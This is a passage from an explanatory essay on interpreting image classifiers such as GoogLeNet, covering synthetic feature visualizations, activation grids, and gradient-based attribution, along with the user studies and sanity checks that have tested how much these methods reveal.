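In the example, the guess would be 30 and the error at most 30. Geirhos and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee a smaller error by also using the two images where the extremes occur. For any such method, there is a function with the same two images and the same two values for which the method is wrong, on some input, by at least half the range. This holds even if one knows that the function is a neural network, or even a network that ordinary training produced. It is also impossible to guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's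 activation will be closer to the maximum or to the minimum. Guarantees require much stronger knowledge, such as a tight limit on how quickly the activation can change as the image changes.

The theorem is about the worst case, which classifiers aren't trained to produce. Participants in Borowski's experiments predicted activations much better than chance, but the experiments used photographs from the two ends of each channel's activation range, where knowing the maximum helps most. Most activations in a semantic dictionary are well below the maximum, and the experiments don't show whether synthetic images help people predict those.

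Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who can modify a network can make its synthetic images show almost anything while barely changing its behaviour on photographs.

### What the tests left out

The interfaces of Olah and colleagues show the synthetic image alongside a photograph, the position where the neuron fired and the strength of its activation, and often an estimate of how much the neuron contributed to the label. The experiments on single channels included none of this additional information. A vague picture of something brown and drooping may be enough for someone who also sees that the channel fires only at the puppy's ear in the photograph. Other experiments have tested whether complete interfaces help people predict a classifier's decisions.

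This defence is reasonable but incomplete. In the experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, showing people five photographs and four synthetic images together, which is how researchers often look at a channel, led to no better performance than showing them photographs alone. The cursor's position can also give users enough information to hide how little a picture tells them, because a user pointing at an ear will see an ear in almost any picture.

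Another reply is that the experiments tested the wrong units. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on explaining vision models, suggests that testing individual neurons may be inadvisable and proposes repeating such studies with meaningful directions instead. If a channel responds to several unrelated things, there is no single cause for a picture to show. This could explain why people found the task with the covered photographs so hard in every condition. It doesn't explain why photographs worked better than synthetic images in the other task, since both illustrated the same channels.

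Even Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the images to explore a network, though not to confirm a claim about it, and always together with other methods such as dataset examples. A semantic dictionary could follow this advice by treating a picture of a floppy ear as a guess about the neuron, which the user would test on photographs before reporting that the floppy ear detector fired. It would also be sensible to show dataset examples beside the pictures by default, given how well the examples did.

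### Images that look more like photographs

The experiments on GoogLeNet all used the 2017 method, and researchers have since tried to improve on it. One can describe any image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to very fine, each with a strength and a phase, which fixes where its crests fall. The 2017 method adjusts both and favours the broad waves. In deeper networks the fine waves get through anyway and cover the image with a busy pattern that people can't interpret. The method in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), known as MACO, fixes the strengths at their average over real photographs and adjusts only the phases:

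$$x = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left(r\, e^{i\varphi}\right)$$

Here $r$ contains the fixed strengths of the waves, $\varphi$ contains their phases, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into pixels. The paper repeated the covered-photograph task with 174 people, using output-layer units from three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. People who saw images from the 2017 method did no better than those who saw none, while those who saw MACO's images did significantly better. The 2017 method had helped a little on GoogLeNet, so it seems to be less useful on other networks. The paper warns that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well.

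Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, went further and stopped maximizing the activation. They collect 50 reference photographs or, for a hidden neuron, the 50 patches of photographs that activate it most. Then they adjust an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the references. They do this by sorting each channel's activations by size and reducing the differences between the sorted lists. This discourages the repeated eyes and snouts typical of older images, because real photographs don't produce so many high activations at once. For hidden neurons, they also weight each activation by how much it contributed to the target, so that, for example, the grass behind an animal doesn't appear in the image for an ear detector. The weights come from an attribution method, so VITAL also combines feature visualization with attribution, but it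 does so while generating the image rather than in an interface.

In a study with 58 people, participants rated VITAL's images higher than those of the competing methods. When they described an image of a class in their own words, their descriptions were also closer to the class's real name with VITAL. A second study, with 42 people, used the covered-photograph protocol on ResNet50. For nine hidden neurons, people were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method.

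These scores are much higher than the 66% to 68% on GoogLeNet. Since the 2017 method itself reached 87%, the trials must have been easier, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Nine neurons is also a very small sample. Neither study compared VITAL with photographs or with no images, so it is unclear whether VITAL has closed the gap that Borowski and colleagues found.

The rating task for hidden neurons also favours VITAL, because participants judged how well each picture reflected patches that strongly excite the neuron, and VITAL makes its pictures by imitating such patches. A method that copies the statistics of real photographs may also copy features that merely accompany whatever excites the neuron, which synthetic images were supposed to leave out. The weighting by contribution is meant to prevent this, but it is only as reliable as the attribution method behind it. The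 paper also reports that complex scenes such as an ambulance come out badly, and that for one vision transformer the pictures of a scorpion and a water snake do not clearly show the animals.

In May 2026, Zhou, Luo and colleagues offered an explanation, in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, of why maximizing activations produces such strange pictures. The usual procedure looks for the image with the highest value of $s(x) - \lambda R(x)$, where $s$ is the activation, $R$ is a penalty on unnatural images and $\lambda$ sets its weight. This is the same as finding the most probable image under a distribution proportional to $\exp(s(x) - \lambda R(x))$. With many dimensions, the most probable point can be very unlike a typical one. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but that sequence would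 almost never occur, and a typical one has about 600 heads. An image has far more than 1,000 numbers, and the optimized picture corresponds to the all-heads sequence.

Their remedy is to draw typical images instead of searching for the best one. If $p(x)$ is the distribution of natural images, they draw from

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, \exp(\beta\, s(x))$$

where a larger $\beta$ makes strongly activating images more common. Among all distributions with the same average activation, this one departs least from natural images. In practice, $p$ comes from a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, and the activation steers each step.

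They tested the method on 100 learned features of DINOv3, a recent general-purpose vision model. Four people and two AI models rated sets of four images from 1 to 4 on how clearly the images shared a concept, without knowing which method had produced them. The people gave the new method an average of 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that steers a diffusion model with text prompts. Individual raters differed a lot. One gave the new method 2.90 and MACO 2.77, while another gave the new method 3.57 and MACO 1.02.

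Clear images are not necessarily correct, and the raters did not have to predict anything about the features. The method also reintroduces a generative model, which Olah and colleagues had deliberately avoided. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their pictures may favour natural-looking explanations and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the model. If a channel responds to a texture that no photograph contains, the 2017 method could reveal it, but a diffusion model probably would not.

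### Pictures, photographs and heatmaps together

The other study from May 2026, by Colin and colleagues, followed the advice to combine methods. It explained each feature of six vision transformers with a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly excite the feature, and a heatmap over each photograph showing where the feature fires. The researchers made the heatmaps by hiding random parts of each photograph and recording how the activation changed. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed attention checks.

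They also replaced the choice between two photographs, so that people could no longer succeed by elimination. Participants either clicked where they expected the feature to fire in a new photograph, or described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence. Click accuracy was well above chance for all six models, so people who see all three kinds of explanation can often tell where a feature will fire in a new photograph. The clicks were scored against another heatmap, but scoring them with a different attribution method left the models in broadly the same order.

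The study can't show how much the synthetic image contributed to this, because every participant saw the MACO image along with the other two kinds of explanation. Given the earlier results, the photographs and heatmaps may have contributed most, since a heatmap over nine photographs helps a lot in distinguishing the ear from the dog.

Descriptions were harder. The researchers used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to measure how well each description fitted the photographs. The models scored between 0.253 and 0.274, compared with an average of 0.19 for a description from a different feature. The researchers also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were, and DINOv2 came last, as it had on the clicks. Yet of the six models, people felt surest about DINOv2's features, with an average confidence of 3.68 out of 5.

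## Activation grids

A semantic dictionary describes one position at a time, using pictures of a few separate channels. An activation grid covers the whole photograph at once. Each cell stands for one position in a layer and contains a single synthetic image of that position's entire activation vector. For the photograph of the puppy and the kitten, Olah and colleagues build the grid for mixed4d like this:

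1. Run the photograph through GoogLeNet and keep the activations of mixed4d, which form 196 vectors of 528 numbers.
2. For each vector, make a small synthetic image that strongly activates the layer in the direction of that vector.
3. Tile the 196 images in a 14 by 14 mosaic, in the same arrangement as the positions.
4. Scale the area of each cell by the length of its vector.

The photograph is used only in the first step, so a snout that appears in a cell comes from the activations, not the photograph's pixels. Lucid's *Activation Grids*, the notebook that accompanies the article, carries out the first three steps and draws every cell at the same size. Lucent's *Notebook Library* includes a version adapted for PyTorch, a different framework from the one Lucid uses.

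### What each image maximizes

Let $v_i$ be the photograph's activation vector at position $i$, and let $h_i[x, y, :]$ be the vectors that the synthetic image for cell $i$ produces in mixed4d. Up to a constant factor, the notebook maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{196} \sum_{x,y} h_i[x, y, :] \cdot v_i$$

The dot product multiplies the two vectors channel by channel and adds the 528 results, so a channel that fired strongly in the photograph has a large weight. The inner sum runs over all positions that the small image covers. As Lucent's *Native Objectives* explains for single channels, an objective summed over positions tends to repeat the same feature across the image, while an objective for one position shows it once. Two snouts in a cell therefore don't mean the layer detected two snouts there.

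Doubling $v_i$ doubles the score of every possible image, so the highest-scoring image stays the same. This means a patch of blank wall that barely activates the layer can get a picture as vivid as the puppy's face. To show the difference, the article makes each cell's area proportional to the length of its vector. If one vector has length 100 and another has length 25, the first gets a cell with four times the area and twice the width.

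The objective also leaves out some of the information in the vector. A channel that was inactive in the photograph has a weight of zero, so the synthetic image can excite it without changing the score. The synthetic image may also fail to activate weak channels. Suppose a layer had two channels and the photograph gave $v = (3, 1)$. An image that produces $(10, 0)$ scores 30, and one that produces $(8.1, 2.7)$ scores 27. The first image scores higher even though it doesn't activate the weaker channel at all and the second has exactly the proportions of $v$.

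A year later, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, used an objective that puts more emphasis on the angle between the two vectors:

$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}$$

This is the dot product multiplied by the $n$th power of the cosine of the angle. With $n = 4$, the value in Lucid's *Simple Activation Atlas*, the image with the right proportions scores 27 and the other scores 24.3. Exciting a silent channel now also lowers the score, because it makes $h$ longer without raising the dot product. A grid drawn with this objective should represent the vectors more faithfully than the 2018 notebook does.

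### What a grid adds to a semantic dictionary

A grid cell draws on all 528 channels instead of only the four strongest, though very unequally. The vector in the earlier example has activations of 9, 6, 5 and 2 and another 524 of 0.1 each. If an image reproduced this vector exactly, the four strong channels would contribute 146 to the dot product and the 524 weak ones about 5, so the strong channels would still largely determine the picture.

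Combining channels can make an ambiguous one easier to interpret. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars, so its dictionary entry doesn't show which of them made it fire in a given image. If wheel and windscreen detectors fire at the same position, an image that has to excite all of them will probably show a car. Carter and colleagues compare neurons to letters, which are easier to understand when one sees how they commonly form words. There is some evidence that simple combinations produce readable pictures. In *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron gave a black and white mosaic. However, *Feature Visualization* also cautions that hundreds of directions interact in a real network, as they do in a grid cell.

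Because the cells are arranged by their position in the photograph, the user can see where a layer detected fur, an eye or grass, and can compare layers. The grid for mixed3a has 784 cells and the grid for mixed5b has 49. According to Olah and colleagues, the pictures show edges in early layers and more sophisticated shapes and parts of objects in later ones. This progression is partly due to the network's design, because detectors in later layers tend to draw on a larger area of the photograph.

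### Heatmaps, reconstructions and atlases

Unlike a saliency map, an activation grid stays the same whether the user asks about "Labrador retriever" or "tiger cat", because its calculation doesn't involve a class. It shows what the layer detected at the puppy's ear, but not whether this raised or lowered any score.

It is also possible to work backwards from a layer to a single image of the whole scene. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, looked for an image $x$ whose activations $\Phi(x)$ match those of a photograph $x_0$. In essence they minimized

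$$\frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x_0)\|^2}{\|\Phi(x_0)\|^2} + \lambda R(x)$$

where $R$ penalizes unnatural images. This objective does count silent channels and the strength of the activations, which the grid's dot product ignores. They tried it on 100 photographs with a close copy of AlexNet. Every convolutional layer gave back a faithful picture of the photograph, though the picture became fuzzier with depth. Such a reconstruction shows how much information about the photograph survives in a layer, but a slightly blurred dog doesn't reveal which detectors fired. A grid exaggerates what each position detected, so it is easier to interpret but less faithful.

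Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that very different images can have nearly the same activations. When they reconstructed a photograph of a flamingo from the deepest layers, the result showed several flamingos, or parts of them, at various places and sizes. When they weakened the penalty, the activations still matched very well but the images barely resembled anything natural. The picture in each grid cell is probably also one of many that would have scored about as well.

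An activation atlas uses the same kind of picture to summarize many photographs. Carter and colleagues ran a million ImageNet photographs through GoogLeNet and kept one randomly chosen activation vector from each. They arranged the vectors on a plane so that similar ones were close together, divided the plane into squares, averaged the vectors in each square and generated a synthetic image from each average. Neighbouring cells in an atlas therefore show similar activations from unrelated photographs, rather than activations from adjacent places in one photograph, as in a grid. The atlas gives a much broader view of what the network can represent, but the grid is better for following one photograph through the network because its positions correspond from layer to layer. Similar features appear in random places in the atlases of different layers.

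### Making the snouts face the same way

Optimizing the 196 images separately gives a confusing mosaic. The vectors over the puppy's face may all encode a dog's snout but not its direction, so some snouts face left and others right. The notebook describes this as "visually distracting", so its improved version links the images of cells with similar activations.

The code first applies NMF to the 196 by 528 table of activations, which gives six groups of channels that tend to fire together and a weight $g_{ij}$ for how strongly group $j$ is present in cell $i$. It scales these weights so that the largest in each group is 1. Every cell has its own set of image parameters, $U_i$, and every group has a set that its cells share, $G_j$. The image for cell $i$ is

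$$I_i = \sigma\left(0.7\, U_i + 0.5 \sum_{j=1}^{6} g_{ij}\, G_j\right)$$

where $\sigma$ converts the result into valid colours. The notebook gives no reason for the values 0.7 and 0.5 or for the choice of six groups.

Sharing changes which of the many high-scoring images the optimization finds for each cell. It does not change the objective or limit what a cell can show. $U_i$ can cancel the shared part, so each cell "could optimize to any image", according to the notebook.

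*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) explains the effect with two numbers, $x$ and $y$, that each have to minimize $(z^2 - 1)^2$. The best values are 1 and −1, and if $x$ and $y$ start at random and move separately, they end up with the same sign half the time. If instead $x = u_x + s$ and $y = u_y + s$, with a shared part $s$, every pair of solutions is still available. But when $u_x$, $u_y$ and $s$ all start as random draws from the same normal distribution, $x$ and $y$ already have the same sign two-thirds of the time before optimization begins. Optimization then moves $s$ in response to both numbers.

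In the grid, the pull towards agreement is stronger than the weights 0.7 and 0.5 alone would make it. To save memory, the code optimizes a random batch of 64 cells at each step. Each cell is included in less than a third of the steps, and its own parameters get new gradients only then. The parameters shared by a large group of cells get new gradients at almost every step, from many cells together.

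A smooth grid is therefore partly a product of the drawing method. The sharing is based on groups that come from the activations, so cells with nothing in common share little. If a whole region looks like fur, the vectors there probably do have a lot in common. But if every snout in the region faces left, the picture can't show whether the layer detected left-facing snouts or detected snouts of no particular direction, which the drawing procedure then made face left. Redrawing the grid without sharing is a quick check, because the snouts should still face left if the activations contain that direction. To find out whether two neighbouring cells have similar activations, calculating the cosine of the angle between their vectors is safer than comparing their pictures.

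### What the pictures can hide

The layer mixed4d may detect several things at the edge of the puppy's ear, such as the ear, the fur, a curved outline and the lawn behind it, but the grid shows one image for all of them. If that image looks like a furry flap with green streaks, the user can't tell whether the green comes from a separate grass detector or from an ear detector that also responds to green. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that dividing a layer by position leaves concepts detected at the same position entangled. A semantic dictionary for the same cell would at least list its strongest channels separately, so the two displays work better together.

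Two cells can also look alike when their vectors differ. In the toy example with two channels, $(3, 1)$ and $(3, 0.5)$ could both produce an image that excites only the first channel. This would hide the difference between the cells, even if the second channel strongly affected later layers. Sharing parameters makes this more likely, because it favours similar images when several would fit the activations about equally well.

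One picture can also stand for two unrelated things. In an atlas, Carter and colleagues noticed an image that could be either the red stitching on a baseball or a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, GoogLeNet classified the photograph as "great white shark". With a larger baseball, the label changed to "baseball". They tested ten patches found this way on 1,000 photographs each, and the label changed to the intended class in about two cases out of five. This is good evidence that people can learn something true about GoogLeNet from pictures of activation vectors. However, they picked the comparisons by hand from atlases filtered by each activation's effect on a class, which a plain grid does not show.

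Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of activation grids. The experiments on synthetic images, such as those by Zimmermann and colleagues, tested pictures of single units. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* showed participants images in a 2 by 2 arrangement, but all four were of the same unit. A test of grids could show people a grid without its photograph and ask which of two photographs it came from. The two photographs would need similar layouts, or people could choose correctly by matching the animal's outline without understanding any of the pictures in the grid.

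When the cells are scaled, their size shows only how strongly the layer responded at each position, so readers may also mistake a large cell for an important one. Carter and colleagues note that ImageNet has very few classes for people, although people appear in many of its photographs. In a photograph of a man holding a puppy, the cells over his face could be among the largest in the grid and still contribute little to the score for "Labrador retriever". Carter and colleagues also found that background detectors can contribute mainly to one class even when their overall strength is low. Scaling the cells by influence instead would require estimating how much each position contributed to the class score.

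## Attribution to positions and to channels

Olah and colleagues use attribution to find out whether a detection mattered for the label, applying it to hidden layers instead of pixels. A user can then ask whether the floppy ear that mixed4d detected at some position contributed to the label "Labrador retriever".

### The linear formula

The method is a linear approximation. A neuron's attribution to a class is its activation times the rate at which the class score rises as that activation increases:

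$$R_c[x, y, k] = a[x, y, k]\;\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a[x, y, k]}$$

Here $k$ is the channel and $c$ is the class. If a neuron has an activation of 5, and the score for "Labrador retriever" would rise by 0.2 for each additional unit of activation, its attribution is 5 × 0.2 = 1. The formula applies the rate of 0.2 to the whole range from 0 to 5, although the derivative only describes the rate very close to 5. One backward pass through the network computes the rates for all 103,488 neurons in mixed4d.

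No one can read that many attributions, so the article adds them up. Spatial attribution sums over the channels at each position, and channel attribution sums over the positions of each channel:

$$R_c[x, y] = \sum_k R_c[x, y, k], \qquad R_c[k] = \sum_{x, y} R_c[x, y, k]$$

For mixed4d, this leaves 196 numbers per class for positions or 528 for channels. The same formula works for any other set of neurons, including the groups made by matrix factorization in the article.

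Google's announcement, also titled *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, describes the result as how much a floppy ear increases the probability of a Labrador retriever. The formula in fact estimates a contribution to the score, and the two can have opposite signs. Differentiating the softmax shows how they are related:

$$\frac{\partial \log P_c}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a} - \sum_j P_j\,\frac{\partial S_j}{\partial a}$$

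The second term is the average effect on all the classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the network gives "Labrador retriever" and "golden retriever" a probability of 0.5 each, and an ear detector contributes 2 to the Labrador score and 3 to the golden retriever score. The average is 2.5, so the detector makes "Labrador retriever" slightly less probable even though its attribution to that class is +2. Comparing the attributions to two rival classes, as one of the article's figures does, avoids the mistake of assuming that a positive attribution makes a class more probable.

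### What the totals leave out

Take a layer with two channels, A and B, and two positions, and suppose the four neurons have these attributions to one class:

| | Channel A | Channel B | Total for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | +3 | −2 | 1 |
| Position 2 | −1 | +4 | 3 |
| Total for the channel | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Spatial attribution gives 1 and 3, so both positions seem to support the class. Channel attribution gives 2 and 2, so the two detectors seem equally helpful. Neither display shows that A helped at position 1 and hurt at position 2, or that B did the opposite. Combining the two sets of totals wouldn't show this either, because they would be the same if each channel contributed 0.5 at position 1 and 1.5 at position 2, in which case no neuron would count against the class.

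The article calls both kinds of total "extremely lossy" and says they "can miss important parts of the story". A channel that contributes +5 at one position and −5 at another has a total of zero, so it would never appear in a list of the most important channels. Adding up the positive and negative attributions separately would easily prevent this. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) similarly splits an image into the parts that excite a feature and the parts that inhibit it, and studies images that do both at once.

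The formula also assigns zero attribution to neurons that did not fire, because it multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient. If GoogLeNet doesn't label a puppy "tiger cat", that may be partly because its cat-face detectors did not fire, but their attribution to "tiger cat" will still be zero.

### The two interfaces

The interface for positions starts with the activation grid and adds attribution to it in several steps:

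1. For each position in a layer, calculate the attribution to all 1,000 classes. In mixed4d this gives a table of 196 rows and 1,000 columns.
2. Compress each row to a few numbers with dimensionality reduction, and turn these into a colour.
3. Lay the colours over the activation grid.
4. When the user points at a cell, list the classes to which that position contributes most.
5. At the same time, overlay heatmaps on the grids of the other layers, to show which of their positions have the strongest connection with the chosen one.

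Unlike a saliency map, this display covers all the classes in one picture. Positions that support similar classes should have similar colours, so the puppy and the kitten should stand out from each other before the user chooses a label. The colours are only a guide to where to point, because a few numbers can't preserve all the differences among 1,000 classes. The list in step 4 contains the actual attributions.

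To find what contributed to a position in mixed5a, step 5 uses the same formula but replaces the class score with a measure of how strongly that position fired, such as the length of its activation vector. It then calculates the attribution of every position in mixed4d to that measure. The heatmap over mixed4d might be bright at the puppy's ears and snout.

The interface for channels lists the channels that contribute most to the output, each with its synthetic image from the semantic dictionary. Pointing at a channel shows a heatmap over the photograph and a list of the classes that the channel supports most. Clicking on it shows the channels in lower layers that contributed most to it and the channels in higher layers that it supports most. For example, one could start at a floppy-ear channel in mixed4d, then move down to the fur and curve detectors that contributed to it, or up to any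 dog-head detectors it supports.

The heatmap in this interface shows the channel's activations, which are easy to mistake for attributions. In the example with two positions, the heatmap for channel A would be bright at both, even though A lowered the score at position 2. Someone who also sees A's total of +2 will naturally assume that it raised the score at both positions.

### Two corrections to the gradient

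The article does not use the true gradient for spatial attribution because GoogLeNet has a max pooling step between mixed4e and mixed5a. In the backward pass, all of a pooling window's gradient goes to the position that had the largest value, even if its neighbour was only slightly smaller, which makes the gradient noisy. The 3 by 3 windows also move two positions at a time, so they overlap unevenly. Some positions are in four windows, some in two and some in only one, which gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern unrelated to the photograph.

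The first correction softens the pooling by sharing the gradient in proportion to the activations, instead of giving all of it to the largest value. Suppose a window contains the activations 6, 3, 1 and 0. The true gradient gives them shares of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the softened version gives 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. Multiplying by the activations, as the formula requires, gives a total of 6 in the first case and 3.6 + 0.9 + 0.1 = 4.6 in the second. The corrected map is smoother, but it assigns this window about a quarter less credit. The loss depends on the window's contents and is zero if all the activations are equal or only one is above zero, so the correction also changes how windows compare with one another.

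A question on the PyTorch forum, *How can I more efficiently reduce noise in the gradient*, includes code for this kind of pooling, adapted from older TensorFlow code. The code takes the gradient of $\sum x^2 / \sum |x|$, with a small constant added to avoid division by zero. For the same window, the derivatives are about 0.74, 0.14, −0.26 and −0.46. The total credit is again 4.6, but the neuron with an activation of 1 now receives −0.26, although a small change to that neuron in the real network would not affect the window's output. The softened gradient can therefore make a weak detection look like evidence against a class.

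Olah and colleagues say only that the second correction cancels out the checkerboard patterns. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2018 method as Gaussian blurring, which replaces each value with a weighted average of the values around it. If a position with an attribution of +4 is next to one with −1, blurring brings the two values closer together and may turn the negative one positive. This is acceptable in a map meant to show roughly where the evidence is, but it is a problem for a reader who wants to know whether a particular cell counted against the label.

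A more basic worry about changing the gradient but not the network is that the map may no longer explain the original model. Herdt and colleagues raised this about convolutions that move two positions at a time, which cause a similar checkerboard. They built the network whose true gradient is the corrected one and measured its accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy fell from 73.29% to 53.25% for the classifier ResNet34, but only from 76.15% to 73.00% for ResNet50. When they instead trained small replacement parts to imitate the original convolutions, ResNet34 kept an accuracy of 73.12% and the maps were still smoother. None of these networks is GoogLeNet, and none of these changes softens max pooling, so the figures don't show how far off the 2018 maps are. They do show that a correction that seems harmless can amount to explaining a noticeably different classifier.

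The article describes the corrections as an additional trick for spatial attribution only. Without them, the 196 spatial attributions and the 528 channel attributions would have the same total, as in the table, where it is 4. With them, the two totals generally differ for the same photograph and class.

### Class activation mapping and TCAV

Class activation mapping gets by without any gradient. It applies to networks that average each channel of the last convolutional layer over all positions and then calculate the class scores as weighted sums of the averages. GoogLeNet does this after mixed5b, which has 49 positions:

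$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{ck}\,\frac{1}{49}\sum_{x, y} a[x, y, k]$$

The class activation map for class $c$ has the value $\sum_k w_{ck}\, a[x, y, k]$ at each position. The derivative of $S_c$ with respect to each activation is $w_{ck}/49$, so spatial attribution at mixed5b gives the same map divided by 49. The linear formula is exact at this layer, so the attributions add up to the score minus the constant $b_c$.

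Grad-CAM extends the idea to other layers and networks. It averages the gradient of each channel over the positions, multiplies the channel's activations by this average, adds up the channels and sets negative results to zero. Suppose all four neurons in the earlier table have an activation of 1, so that their attributions equal their gradients. The average gradient is then 1 for both channels, so Grad-CAM gives 2 at both positions, while spatial attribution gives 1 and 3. Averaging removes a lot of noise, which is one way to avoid the corrections, but it assumes that a channel has the same effect at every position.

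Olah and colleagues compare channel attribution with TCAV, which Been Kim and colleagues developed at about the same time. TCAV starts from a concept that a person chooses, such as stripes. The person collects photographs with and without stripes, trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in some layer, and uses the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary to represent "striped". The directional derivative of the "zebra" score is positive if moving the activations slightly toward "striped" would raise the score. TCAV computes this derivative for many zebra photographs and reports the share for which it is positive.

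TCAV can therefore test a concept that no single channel represents, and its result applies to a class, not just to one photograph. But it can test only concepts that someone has chosen beforehand. Channel attribution needs no list of concepts, and it may reveal an unexpected detector, provided the synthetic image makes clear what the detector responds to. TCAV also does not account for how strongly the concept is present in the photograph, whereas the linear formula multiplies by the activation.

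### Failed reliability checks

When the article appeared, there were already serious doubts about attribution. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, trained a small network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, and adjusted the offsets in its first layer to compensate:

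$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks have the same weights, activations, gradients and answers, but gradient times input gives them different heatmaps because their inputs differ. A white stroke has the value 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, so the strokes get no credit in the second. The researchers also made a shift from a hand-drawn cat to produce a misleading heatmap of their choice. The plain gradient did not change in these tests.

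Zero is a safer reference point for activations than for pixels, because it has a natural meaning in GoogLeNet: the detector did not fire. But it is not always the right one. If a channel has an activation of about 5 for nearly every photograph, the formula credits it with about 5 times its gradient each time, although its activation carries almost no information about which photograph the network was given.

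*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), published a few months after the article, introduced a different test. An explanation of a trained network should change if what the network has learned is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor of GoogLeNet, with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the heatmaps before and after. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back, looked the same even with random weights. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, with similar results.

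Gradient times input, the formula the article uses, gave mixed results. In the heatmaps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after the researchers had randomized many layers. The ranking of pixels by the size of their attribution also stayed similar, but the signs became meaningless almost as soon as the top layers were random. Multiplying by the input puts the input's shape into the map, whatever the gradient contains.

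The same thing should happen in a hidden layer. If someone randomized only the weights above mixed4d, the activations in mixed4d would not change, and a map of the sizes of the attributions would probably still show a recognizable puppy and kitten. The article's interface gives some protection to readers who look beyond the brightness of the cells, because it also names the classes that each position supports, and with random weights those names would be nonsense.

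*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the test's outcome depends on the task. Both the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation passed on tasks designed so that several objects appear but only one determines the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradient unmodified is sensitive to randomized weights. Channel attribution also leaves the gradient unmodified, but spatial attribution with softened pooling modifies it, so the finding does not cover that method. Passing the test shows that a method is sensitive to the weights, but the method can still be wrong.

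### Credit for joint effects

Olah and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection themselves. If an output depends on inputs that act together, there may be no correct way to divide the credit. Consider

$$y = \max(0,\; a + b - 1)$$

with $a = b = 1$, so that $y = 1$. Start with both inputs at zero and add them one at a time. If $a$ comes first, the output stays at 0, and it rises to 1 when $b$ arrives, so $b$ seems to deserve all the credit. If $b$ comes first, $a$ does. Attribution of this kind is path-dependent: the answer changes with the route from "nothing present" to "everything present". The linear formula looks only at the endpoint, where the derivative is 1 for each input. It gives 1 to $a$ and 1 to $b$, which makes 2 for an output of 1.

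The extra credit comes from the −1 in the formula for $y$, which belongs to neither input. The attributions are still meaningful, since removing either input would lower the output by 1, but they can't be shares of the output.

The opposite error occurs when either of two inputs is enough to produce the full output. Let $y = \min(1, a + b)$, again with $a = b = 1$. The output is at its maximum of 1, so a small change in either input has no effect, and the formula assigns zero to both.

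| Output at $a = b = 1$ | Linear formula gives $a$, $b$ | Output lost by removing one input | Output lost by removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\max(0, a + b - 1) = 1$ | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\min(1, a + b) = 1$ | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, so the problem in the second row could realistically occur. If any two of them are enough to fully activate a later dog's-head neuron, the formula may give each of them very little credit, and a user would conclude that ears did not matter.

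*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) had proposed a remedy, called integrated gradients, a year before the article. The method starts from a baseline that represents "nothing present", such as a black image. It averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, then multiplies each input's average gradient by the total change in that input. This gives ½ to each input in both rows of the table. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the actual input and at the baseline.

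Integrating along a straight line is a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is smaller all along the line. Averaging over the possible orders of adding the inputs, a method from economics, gives each input ½. They call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, without a baseline, no method can both make the attributions add up to the output and give zero to inputs that have no effect. If a network always outputs 1, for example, no input has any effect, so every attribution must be zero, but the attributions would also have to add up to 1.

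*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of 105 works, argues that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a heatmap means little unless they are stated. The 2018 article said that the exact method did not matter for its purposes and that almost any other could easily be substituted. The interfaces would indeed still work as software with a different method. However, the survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which two explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. A user who swapped one method for another could easily get a different list of important channels.

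### Testing the article's defence

Olah and colleagues said that path dependence was clearly not a concern between adjacent layers, where the mapping is essentially linear. For layers further apart, they believed it was not a dominating concern, because in their experience attribution from high-level features to the output is much more consistent than attribution from the input.

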